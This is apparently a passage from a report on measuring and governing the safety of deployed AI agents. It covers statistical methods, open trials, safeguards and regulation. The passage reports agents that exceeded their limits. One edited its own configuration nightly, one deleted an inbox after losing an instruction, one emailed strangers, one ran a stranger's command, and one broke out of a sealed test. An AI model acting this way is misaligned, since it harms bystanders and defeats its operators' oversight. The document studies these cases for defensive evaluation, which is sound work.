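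Common failures can be measured with a manageable number of episodes. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 clean episodes are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a failure rate is below 5%. Rarer failures are harder to measure, as Kaur shows with an example of 520 prompts, the size of the well-known benchmark AdvBench. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 about 59% of the time, and a model that fails half as often would pass about 77% of the time, so a clean result hardly helps to tell them apart.

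A good attacker can provide more evidence of safety than a bigger test. Suppose an attack works on 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the agent is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts to provide as much evidence. If the attack worked on 90% of safe agents too, its failure would provide no evidence. A high success rate, like the 85% in the *OpenART* arena, is therefore not enough to determine how reassuring a failed attack would be.

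The simple bound also assumes that each episode starts fresh, which is inaccurate for an agent that keeps its files. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, such as an agent setting up its own servers. Testers start the agent ten times at each step, and it fails all 40 times. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports the same claim for only ten attempts. An agent with persistent memory is closer to the second case, and it could make ten attempts in an afternoon.

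Both figures depend on the assumption that the agent's chance of success at each step is never higher in deployment than in the test, whatever it has learned along the way. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and acknowledge that the test doesn't check it. It is a precise version of external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the study. In these terms, the strong claim is that no closed test can show that the transport assumption holds in open-ended deployment.

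### Agents that influence one another

Agents that talk to each other, read the same posts or answer the same questions tend to fail together, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 independent agents. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Kish (1965). For communities of B agents each,

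design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1),

where ρ is the correlation within communities, meaning the share of all variation that lies between communities and not inside them. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the effective sample.

If 1,000 agents are divided into 20 communities of 50, and outcomes within each community have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 49 = 5.9. The effective sample size is then about 169. If no agent fails during the study, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent agents.

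Adding agents to the same communities hardly increases the effective sample. With 500 agents in each of the 20 communities, the study has 10,000 agents but an effective sample of only 196. With 50 agents in each of 40 communities, it has 2,000 agents and an effective sample of 339. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore look for more communities before larger ones.

Few studies have measured the correlation in real groups of agents. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave groups of eight copies of one model a budget to divide. Some groups talked for 30 rounds and others didn't talk. Every agent took a ten-question personality test, unrelated to the budget, before and after. Answers changed about 0.9 points more, summed over five traits, in the groups that talked. The correlation within groups ranged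 from −0.079 to 0.129, which implies a design effect of up to 1.91.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting group counts as one observation, however many agents it contains. The shift in answers doesn't establish this, because a whole group can change without its members becoming correlated. Agents that worked alone through a similar number of model calls also shifted, by about three quarters as much, and some of the measured correlations were negative. Counting each group once is still a sensible precaution because it doesn't require an estimate of ρ. The drawback is that the 20 communities in the example count as 20 observations instead of 169.

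Agents' results can be correlated even if the agents never interact. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in agents' memories, used 36 facts in 360 separate runs, ten for each fact. The correlation among runs with the same fact was 0.077, which raised the number of runs needed in each group from 97 to 164.

### Who gets the new version

Interference occurs when treating one subject of a study changes the outcome of another. Suppose a company runs many shop agents, and hagglers talk them into selling at a loss in 2% of conversations. The company gives a patch to a random half of the agents, and the patch works perfectly. All the hagglers then move to the unpatched half, where the failure rate rises to 4%. The trial shows a difference of four percentage points, but patching every agent would lower the failure rate by only two points.

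Interference can also hide a benefit. If the patch stops agents from passing on a false claim, their unpatched neighbours hear it less often too, so the two halves look similar.

The usual remedy is to randomise whole communities. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) explains that this works best when subjects have many links inside their own community and few outside it. If the hagglers never leave their own town, a trial that patches every shop in half of the towns correctly finds 0% in the patched towns and 2% in the others. On a site like Moltbook, where an agent can read any community, the separation would be much weaker. Researchers can at least report what share of messages passes between communities.

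A trial of this kind needs enough communities to make a chance result unlikely. With three on each side, there are only 20 ways to assign them. If a difference in either direction counts, there is a 10% chance that every community on one side will score higher than every community on the other by luck alone. With four on each side, there are 70 ways, and the chance falls to about 3%. Adding agents to each community doesn't change these odds.

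In a staggered release, every community eventually gets the new version, but in random order. Each week, researchers compare communities that have it with those still waiting. A holiday or a new scam affects both groups, so it doesn't distort the comparison. The company also avoids exposing everyone at once.

Staggering the release can help even when nobody knows which agents influence which. *Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (2026), on experiments with interference, cites work on this approach. Broadly, researchers watch the overall failure rate as the treated share grows and extend the trend to 100%. This can go wrong if the hagglers always move to whichever shops remain unpatched. The overall rate then stays at 2% until the company patches the last shop, so a trend line drawn halfway through would predict no benefit. Releasing the patch one whole town at a time avoids the problem, as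 long as the hagglers don't move between towns.

### Incidents nobody found

Researchers can estimate how many incidents they missed by comparing two independent detectors. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose a log monitor finds 60 incidents, customer complaints reveal 50, and 30 incidents appear on both lists. The complaints caught half of the monitor's 60. If they catch half of all incidents, and they caught 50, the total must be about

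60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

The two detectors together found 80 different incidents, so they missed about 20. A common correction for small counts gives 99 instead of 100.

The estimate depends on the detectors being independent, and the counts can't confirm that they are. Suppose there are another 100 incidents that neither the monitor nor the customers can notice. The lists would be the same, but the real total would be 200. More generally, if the same incidents are easy for both detectors to catch, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

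Dependence can also push the estimate up. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate the number of links between mathematical results using two searches, one for citations by label and one for citations by name. An author who cites a result one way doesn't need to cite it the other way, so the searches overlapped very little and the estimated total was too high. Two safety monitors would have the same problem if one checked only messages and the other only payments.

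A second AI monitor adds little independent evidence to the first. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judged the same software packages, and their combined answers were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. Asking the same model repeatedly is no better. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

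In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method on a closely related problem, counting actions that are missing from an agent's logs. The test system replayed recorded agent sessions while Theodoro repeatedly shut down and restarted the software that passes log entries along. A separate ledger held the true count. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of data problems, and if those count as misses, the result no longer clearly meets the 90% target.

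Most of the success came from a record of the system's final state and of what it had sent out. Without that record, the interval contained the truth in only 10 of the 277 runs. The other two logs passed through relays that failed at the same times, so they were far from independent. Likewise, only the mailbox itself showed that Ash had not deleted the email.

The method can also fail without warning. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost an additional fifth of the actions that leave no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true value only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before. The method also failed when records were matched by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier, and when a tool ran many actions under a single log entry. Theodoro therefore recommends checking six conditions in the design of the logging system, because the estimate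 won't show that one of them has failed.

### Comparing this month with last month

An agent's failure rate can change because the agent changed or because its surroundings did. Keeping a random group of agents on the old version helps separate the two. Suppose the failure rate falls from 2% to 1% among updated agents and from 2% to 1.2% among the rest. The update then accounts for only 0.2 percentage points of the improvement. The other 0.8 points may have come from customers growing bored with testing the agents, as Anthropic's staff did with the agent that ran their office shop. The old version can't serve as a comparison forever, because its provider may withdraw the model and an operator shouldn't leave a known danger in place for the sake of a study.

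Tests go out of date as well. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. They suggest keeping one stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and a second that testers update with newly discovered flaws. If an agent improves only on the stable set, it may have learned the published answers. They also recommend repeating runs and reporting worst-case results, because averages can hide rare, severe failures.

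These comparisons work only if researchers know which version ran. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AGENT-RISK* that old logs become unrepresentative after an undeclared change to a tool or to the model behind an unchanged name. The personality study had this problem in one of its side experiments. The groups that talked ran on a model its provider called "deepseek-chat", while the groups that didn't talk ran on "deepseek-v4-flash", and the exact revisions are unknown. Any difference between those groups could come from the model instead of the conversation.

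A useful version record would cover the model, harness, instructions, tools, tool permissions, and contents of the agent's memory at the start of each episode. It should also cover changes in how people report failures. The driverless-car company Waymo (2025) publishes notes with its crash data that list what changed in each release, including a change in the federal reporting rules that June.

Good records also let researchers replay a failure from the field in a closed test. They restore the agent's files, memory and remaining budget to a saved point, change one thing and let the agent continue. Zhao and colleagues used this method to predict the effect of new safety checks on an agent that ran commands in a sandbox. They couldn't tell from a log of 7,200 episodes whether either of two checks was acceptable, because both checks let the agent try again after a refusal, and the log contained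 no refusals. Rerunning only the affected episodes from saved states led to the same decisions as a live test, with half as many calls to the agent.

Replay depends on restoring everything that affected the agent's behaviour. When several agents shared a workspace, reruns that started with a clean workspace predicted their live behaviour poorly. Replay therefore suits failures caused by the agent's files, tools and messages, rather than by a live market or a customer's mood.

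### Six things to report

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for open-world evaluations, drawn from their app-store trial and a survey of similar projects:

1. **Say what the study measures.** Anthropic's agents built a C compiler that impressed people who compared it with earlier AI work and disappointed people who compared it with professional software. A clear statement beforehand of what success would prove might have prevented some of that argument.
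2. **Record every human intervention.** The record should say when, why and how a person stepped in. Even the decision to blame a crash on the harness and not on the agent is a judgement that readers should be able to check.
3. **Analyse the logs and publish them.** Outsiders can then check the conclusions and look for things the first readers missed.
4. **Monitor in real time.** Reading the logs afterwards isn't enough.
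5. **Do a dry run.** Otherwise, faults in the set-up get mixed up with faults in the agent.
6. **Report the cost.** Agents often achieve more with a larger budget, so a result without its cost is hard to interpret.

One review of published open-world evaluations found that almost all of them omitted something important, such as public logs or a record of interventions. Its six recommendations are designed for measuring what agents can do, however, and they don't cover exposure, such as the number of episodes run, which is needed to measure safety. A report could follow all six and describe three alarming failures, yet leave readers unable to tell whether they came from ten episodes or ten million.

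### What driverless cars have that agents lack

Driverless cars show what a mature safety record can look like. Waymo publishes the miles its cars have driven without a human driver in each area, which totaled about 271 million by the end of June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's comparison with human drivers, which found 841 fewer crashes with injuries. These figures imply about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance.

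Estimates for the rarest events are more uncertain. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths over 271 million miles, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With only three events, the 95% upper bound is nearly eight, so the data support a reduction of at least about 87%.

Building a human benchmark for Waymo's crash rates takes as much work as accumulating the miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched human crash data to the places, road types and vehicle types in Waymo's service. Newer human-driven cars with driver-assistance features are a tougher benchmark, but using them reduced Waymo's advantage in bodily-injury claims only from 92% to 90%, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational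 Design Domain Shift* (2026).

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, also supports the overall result. It covered about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But the results differed widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). If results vary this much between cities for one company's cars, an agent's failure rate in one company's office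 may be a poor guide to its failure rate at another company.

General-purpose agents have no standard unit of exposure like the mile for cars. One episode may be a 30-second question and another a six-week project with payment access, and the agents' logs belong to thousands of operators. Incidents are also harder to count, because a car crash usually leaves damage that somebody notices, while an agent can leak an email without anyone finding out. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, so it can show that one kind of crash makes up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars, but not that the cars crash less often. Researchers who have only a list of agent incidents face the same limitation.

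Researchers also lack human error rates to compare with those of agents. Police and insurers have recorded car crashes for decades, but nobody keeps statistics on how often human assistants forward private emails or invent phone numbers. For some agent activities, such as reading a public forum every 30 minutes and acting on what it says, no human does a comparable job. Narrow tasks are more promising because shops already record refunds and banks already record disputed payments, regardless of whether a person or an agent was responsible.

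### A study plan with numbers

Suppose a company wants to release an agent that buys household goods online and haggles with sellers. The households belong to 40 buying groups of 50, and the agents in each group share tips about sellers. The company counts a failure whenever an agent tries to make a payment its user hasn't authorised, even if somebody blocks it. The exposure is the number of purchases. (All the results below are invented to show the arithmetic.)

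In the closed tests, a fresh copy of the agent makes each of 3,000 purchases in a sealed market. The agent never fails, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. Automated attackers then try to trick it, and the company reports those results separately because ordinary sellers are less persistent. The company also runs eight sealed groups of 50 agents for a week and plants a false tip in four of the groups to see how far it spreads. Before the next stage, the company writes down the failure rate it expects there.

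**Supervised trial.** With consent and stopping rules in place, 40 volunteers each let an agent make 15 purchases from real sellers. A person records what the agent is about to do, then approves each payment. If purchases by the same agent have a correlation of 0.1, the 600 purchases provide about as much information as 250 independent ones, and even a trial with no failures would leave an upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate. This is too high to confirm the 0.1% rate, but the trial can reveal situations that the sealed market left out.

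Three failures occur, all with sellers who ask for a deposit. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, three or more failures in 600 independent purchases would happen only about 2% of the time, so the closed test probably missed something. The company adds deposits to the sealed market, fixes the agent and repeats the 3,000 purchases. It also tries the fixed agent on the three recorded failures, starting from the saved states.

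**Monitored release.** Every two weeks, the company releases the agent to ten more randomly chosen groups of households. Households still waiting for the agent shop for themselves, providing a human comparison. If each household makes five purchases a week, agents make 50,000 purchases over eight weeks and people make 30,000.

Bank disputes reveal 12 failures by agents, an audit of the logs reveals ten, and six appear in both. This overlap suggests about 20 failures in all, or 0.04% of purchases, including four that neither method found. The rate is below the closed test's upper bound, which is some evidence that the second test carried over to these households and sellers. To judge the uncertainty, the company compares the rates of whole groups instead of treating the 50,000 purchases as independent. If purchases within a group have a correlation of even 0.01, the 50,000 are equivalent to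 about 3,700 independent ones.

People have no logs to audit, so agents and people can be compared only on disputes. Agents had 12 disputes in 50,000 purchases (2.4 per 10,000), and people had nine in 30,000 (3 per 10,000). A gap that small could easily be due to chance. A company that compared the agents' 20 estimated failures with the people's nine disputes would wrongly conclude that the agents did worse.

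When the company later changes the model, it keeps four randomly chosen groups on the old version for a month and replays the 16 failures it found on the new one. The new version might handle all 16 correctly and still repeat the four or so failures that neither the banks nor the auditors noticed.

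## Objections to open trials and safeguards for bystanders

The plan for the shopping agent assumes that a supervised trial with real sellers is an acceptable way to learn whether the agent is safe. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that researchers must deal with the risks of open-ended AI before large-scale deployment. If researchers must show that an agent is safe before they deploy it, they can't use deployment to show that it is safe.

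Sheth and colleagues use Hughes and colleagues' definition of "open-ended", which requires both novelty and learnability. Few deployed agents meet it, but Sheth and colleagues think agents with lasting memory carry some of the same risks in a weaker form.

### Why safety might have to come first

The later outputs of such a system are hard to foresee, so Sheth and colleagues treat safety as something that can expire. They define the estimated risk of a later output A as

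R(A) = E[h(A) | M],

where h is the harm it does and M is everything the observer has learned so far. An output is acceptably safe if R stays below some threshold. A safety certificate fails when the next outputs meet the threshold and later ones don't. (Taken literally, the formula covers only dangers that the observer can already foresee, whereas the argument is mostly about those nobody can.)

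Their second reason is emergent misalignment. Designers give such a system no fixed goal to check its behaviour against, and it may acquire drives they never intended. Humans similarly acquired a taste for sugar while evolution was selecting them for leaving descendants. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Its operator noticed the change in behaviour two weeks later.

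Controls can also stop working over time. Another OpenClaw agent had been told to ask before acting on a user's email. When its context window filled up, the harness compressed its history and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.

Both incidents involved ordinary agents, and standard engineering could have prevented them. An email tool that requires the user's confirmation before deleting anything works no matter what the agent forgets. The mathematical argument is also weaker than it looks, because outputs can be novel and hard to predict without being harmful. The learnability condition even supports continued observation, though it doesn't guarantee that an observer's predictions will become good enough or come in time.

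Sheth and colleagues add that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. They point to OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its public library of add-ons. Almost any software launched in a hurry would be expected to have such problems, so this example doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. A spending cap, for instance, would make a music-composing agent safer without slowing it down or making its music less novel.

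The underlying worry predates language-model agents. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman described a tension between creativity and control in search algorithms. They compared two societies trying to develop a technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, so its discoveries may include new weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and share with each other, which greatly slows progress. They didn't know how to get most of the benefits with little of the risk. They also thought some loss of control could be welcome, since much of what people value, such as love and justice, came from departing from evolution's incentive to survive and reproduce.

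### Observing, testing and releasing

Sheth and colleagues take a milder position than their title suggests. They accept more freedom in low-stakes areas such as art and games, and they say they don't want to broadly constrain how open-ended AI develops. They also call for continuous evaluation, because a single round of testing can't settle the safety of a system that keeps changing. By that reasoning, no amount of testing beforehand can settle it either. "Safety first" can then only mean having limits, monitoring and a way to stop the agent in place before it starts, and a supervised trial can meet that condition.

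The dispute is easier to settle if each kind of activity is considered separately. Researchers can observe agents that other people have deployed, run a contained trial of their own, or release agents that nobody can stop.

Many agents already deal with strangers. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that a company's chief technology officer ran an agent that wrote encyclopaedia articles without approval. Volunteer editors had to deal with it, and the agent then wrote blog posts complaining about them, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026) reproduces an email from an agent that said it had a server, a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. A ban on field research would not have stopped either operator.

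Studying agents that others have already deployed adds little risk. Hu and Rong, for example, studied Spore.fun after Phala's team had launched its agents. Observation may also give early warning. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* argues that much of what surprised people about the July 2026 attack had long been visible among the village's agents. But the organisers drew that connection after the attack, and warnings are easier to find in a long record once one knows what happened. A forecast written in advance would be better evidence that observation can give early warning.

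The presence of agents on the internet justifies studying them but not adding more. Studying them can also go beyond observation. If researchers hide a harmless instruction in a Moltbook post to see which agents obey, they are experimenting on agents whose owners never agreed to it.

Running a contained trial adds risk, but researchers can keep that risk small by expanding in stages. If an agent makes an unauthorised payment once in 1,000 purchases, a trial of 600 purchases will result in an average of 0.6 such payments, or none if a person checks and approves each payment. An immediate release covering a million purchases will result in about 1,000. But staging works only if people can bear and repair the worst single failure. If an agent could erase a hospital's only copy of its records, even the smallest live trial is too risky, and the objection holds in full.

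Closed tests can also put outsiders at risk. OpenAI meant its ExploitGym test to be sealed, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in that led staff to replace credentials, work around the clock and contact law enforcement. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) gave agents harmless tasks in software containers and introduced ordinary errors, such as a failing tool. The agents often misbehaved, sometimes with effects in the real world. The researchers checked all outgoing connections only after peer reviewers prompted them to, and found no unauthorised contact with third parties.

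**Releasing agents that nobody can stop** is very hard to defend as research, because researchers would learn little from it that they couldn't learn from a contained trial. An agent with an off switch that nobody uses should behave like an agent without one, unless it has information about the switch that changes its behavior. Researchers would still want to know whether people could shut down an agent without a switch by other means, such as cutting off its hosting, but they can study that on replicas of the networks involved, as Dogariu and Pouwelse did with their self-copying servers.

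### What the trials did to outsiders

Spore.fun's agents sold coins to real people. Hu and Rong report large gains for some traders and infer that others may have lost money, but give no figure. People who buy memecoins usually know they are gambling. Hu and Rong ask whether anyone had adequately explained to buyers the added risk of a coin issued by an autonomous program, and who is responsible for what the program's offspring do.

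The developers also had to choose between rescuing the agents from snipers and not interfering. Without interference, the experiment would have remained a purer test of evolution but would probably have ended quickly. They chose rescue, which weakened the test, and Hu and Rong worry that enough rescues turn the wild into a "digital terrarium". But buyers' money was also at stake, and leaving evolution alone is a poor reason to let people lose money through a fault the developers could fix. Rescuing the agents could also conflict with protecting buyers, as when the first patch against snipers hurt honest buyers.

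OpenLife deleted a default instruction against self-preservation and power-seeking. Masumori and colleagues defend this by saying that people metered the agents' resources, monitored them and could halt any of them. These measures limit how long a harmful action can continue, but they don't necessarily prevent it. One agent ran a command with a key from a stranger's email before anyone could object. It would have been more cautious to delete the instruction in a sealed copy first and compare those agents with others that kept it. That comparison would also have helped separate the effect of the deletion from the effects of other changes during the run.

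The app-store trial imposed a much smaller burden. Kapoor and colleagues stopped their rehearsals short of submission to avoid adding to Apple's review queue, so only the real run submitted an app. They told Apple's security team about the results four weeks before publication, because spammers could copy the method. Setting up the agent took eight hours of work and about $50 in model fees, and building and submitting the app cost another $25. At those prices, a spammer could submit 100 apps for about $2,550 in model fees. The notice gave Apple time to prepare for such spam, but it came too late to affect the trial's own submission, which included an invented phone number.

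On Christmas Day 2025, the agents in AI Village had the goal of doing random acts of kindness, and one emailed the programmer Rob Pike to thank him for his work. Pike was furious. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, found that the agent had extracted Pike's address from a public code repository. Willison objected to the organisers letting agents email strangers without human review, whether or not the emails contained mistakes. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the village, replied that the emails had probably wasted very little of people's time, but that the organisers should have told the agents sooner not to send unsolicited email.

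Other people helped willingly but still had to make up for the agents' failures. Schiavo, who hosted an event for the agents in a San Francisco park in June 2025, received the slides 22 minutes before the event was due to start, along with a QR code that didn't work. For a later goal, the agents recruited 13 volunteers to clean parks in New York and San Francisco. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, a summary written by a language model, reports that the agents' material gave an address three miles from the New York park until an agent noticed. The volunteers did much of the organising themselves, and one cleaned a park in Philadelphia on her own initiative.

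### Limits and a working stop

These cases suggest six safeguards, starting with limits on what an agent can spend and do. A cap on money should cover what the agent can collect from other people as well as its own budget, because an agent with $100 could still sell strangers $50,000 of a worthless coin. Such a cap would also keep researchers from seeing how an agent behaves with a lot of money, which may be when it attracts the most determined attackers.

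Permissions can cover messages too. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* reports that agents in the Village must now request approval before contacting real people or posting on sites for humans. Staff approve a message only if it offers substantial value to the recipient, which agents had often overestimated or ignored. The loss of realism is limited, because researchers can still see from a rejected request whom the agent wanted to contact and what it wanted to write, and they miss only the stranger's reaction.

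However, the village's rule is partly an instruction that an agent could forget. Willison first thought that the organisers should disable the agents' email accounts, then realised that an agent with an unrestricted computer could open a new account elsewhere. A firmer rule would let the computer reach only approved sites and send messages only through the approval tool, which would leave the agent with access to much less of the internet.

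Researchers should also test the stop mechanism before the trial begins. They should use it in the middle of a task, from another location and while a scheduled job is waiting to run, then check that no copy starts up elsewhere. A test of OpenLife would need to include its Escape Pod, which can move a copy of an agent after its host goes down. Researchers also need to be able to stop the agent quickly enough. If it sends one email a minute and its supervisor looks once a day, it can send 1,440 emails between checks. A trial with a good stop mechanism can't show how an agent would fare against people trying to shut it down, but this limitation matters little for ordinary commercial agents, because their operators can stop them.

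### Notice, consent and logs

Affected services should usually know about a trial beforehand. If Apple had known, it could have objected, but its reviewers might also have examined the app more closely than usual. To avoid this, researchers could tell a company's security team the month of the trial and ask it not to tell the reviewers. Some companies might refuse, and trials would then cover only the services most willing to be tested, which may also be the best prepared.

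Apple's reviewers were doing their normal job, but people whose opinions or feelings a trial sets out to change are research subjects and should have a say in whether they take part. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines data from a discontinued experiment in which AI agents posed as people in an online forum. Members objected that nobody had asked for their consent, that the forum banned undisclosed automation, and that some agents had claimed professional expertise or a history of trauma. The study suggests that future guidelines may need to require researchers to consult the whole community, because individual consent doesn't cover harm to a community's shared norms.

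Consent changes what researchers can observe. People who know they are talking to an agent may tease it or forgive its mistakes. The Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a June 2026 experiment that gave agents to participants in a community programme, who were probably more interested in AI than the average stranger. Researchers can keep some of the realism by asking people to join a study in which some messages over several months may come from agents, and telling them afterwards which ones did. Agents could then contact participants unexpectedly, though the participants would still be volunteers.

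Public logs help outsiders to trace harm. Willison could reconstruct the email to Pike because AI Village's website loaded its transcripts. But the transcripts contained email addresses, which Willison removed before quoting from the transcripts. Logs may also contain working passwords or instructions for an attack. Researchers could publish a version without these and let a few outside auditors read the original. OpenLife's researchers are similarly careful about any release of their full code, because people could misuse live, networked agents that modify themselves. This caution protects outsiders but makes the trial harder to repeat. Future agents may also read published logs and recognise the next trial, as Kapoor and colleagues expect.

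### When to end a trial

Researchers should decide before a trial how much harm will end it, because once it is under way they will want to finish it. A serious or irreversible harm should end the trial the first time it happens. Minor harms should end it only if they pass a threshold, because an agent that deals with enough strangers will eventually annoy someone.

Suppose the researchers consider one justified complaint per 100 contacts acceptable, and plan to stop the trial if they receive three within the first 100. If the true rate is 1% and complaints are independent, they will stop the trial about 8% of the time even though the agent is acceptable. If the true rate is 5%, they will stop it about 88% of the time. A threshold of two complaints would stop more trials of bad agents, but it would also stop about 26% of trials of acceptable ones.

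Stopping a trial at the third complaint tends to make the measured complaint rate too high, because the count always ends on a complaint. If that complaint comes at contact 40, the raw rate is 3/40, or 7.5%. The standard correction leaves out the last contact and its complaint, giving 2/39, or about 5.1%. No correction can show what the agent would have done next, such as whether it would have repaired the damage or made it worse. Researchers can restore the agent's saved state in a sealed copy and let it continue there, but they will have to simulate the people who complained.

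## What follows for approval, monitoring and liability

Researchers can end a trial after three complaints, but a company that sells an agent expects to keep it running. The rules for these companies mostly concern the model inside the agent. If safety also depends on the agent's surroundings, the other agents it meets and who can switch it off, a regulator who approves the model has assessed only part of the risk.

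### Approving a model or approving a use

According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), President Trump's executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. Even so, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders can't check whether the government tests how a model behaves as an agent, alone or among other agents.

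Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the order to go further. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for mandatory tests of risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. But mandatory tests can be weak too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would run compulsory evaluations but could not block a release. A developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had the staff for eight evaluations a year and companies released twelve models, four could be released without a finished evaluation.

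The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, and providers of the most advanced models must also address risks that include loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict market access and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

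All these powers follow the model. The duties for general-purpose models don't require anyone to inspect the agents that operators build on it.

The alternative is to approve a particular system for stated conditions. The AI Act comes close to this for high-risk systems, where the duties depend on what the system is for, such as screening job applicants. But the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Raposo (2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*) thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and objects that the postponement only delayed them. Even once the duties apply, they probably won't cover an agent that haggles over household goods, because shopping isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

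An approval for the shopping agent could specify the model and harness, how much the agent may spend, which kinds of seller it may deal with, whether it exchanges tips with other agents, and how quickly its operator can stop it. It would also need an expiry date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later, dozens of agents compete for the same slots and have adapted their tactics, so the old result may no longer hold even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

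A regulator could also approve more purchases as evidence accumulates. Suppose it tolerates at most ten expected unauthorised payments between reviews. After 3,000 test purchases with no unauthorised payments, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, which allows 10,000 live purchases. If those also produce none, the bound falls to 0.03% and the next stage can cover about 33,000. The limits would be lower if purchases tend to fail together. The first stage still relies on the assumption that the closed test's results carry over to live use, but the live purchases test that assumption while the possible damage is small.

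The main drawback is that developers change their agents all the time. If each change restarted the count, an operator might delay a security fix to keep its approval. Regulators could exempt changes that only remove permissions or add checks, and ask for new evidence when an operator changes the model or gives the agent a new power.

Conditions also work better for some kinds of openness than for others. A regulator can limit what an agent may spend or delete, but limiting it to "sellers on the internet" would hardly restrict it, because that excludes nobody.

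### Monitoring across company lines

Approval that expires depends on somebody watching what happens after release. Four official instruments cover this, but with very different force.

| Instrument | Legal force | What it asks for after release | Agents of different operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | law, from December 2027 at the earliest | monitoring and reports of serious incidents | partly |
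| EU AI Act, most advanced models | law, enforceable since August 2026 | continued work on serious risks, incident reports | only through the model |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | guidance | checks for drift, an identity for each agent | warns of the risk |
| NIST agent standards initiative | voluntary standards, in preparation | methods for agent identity and security | studies the risk |

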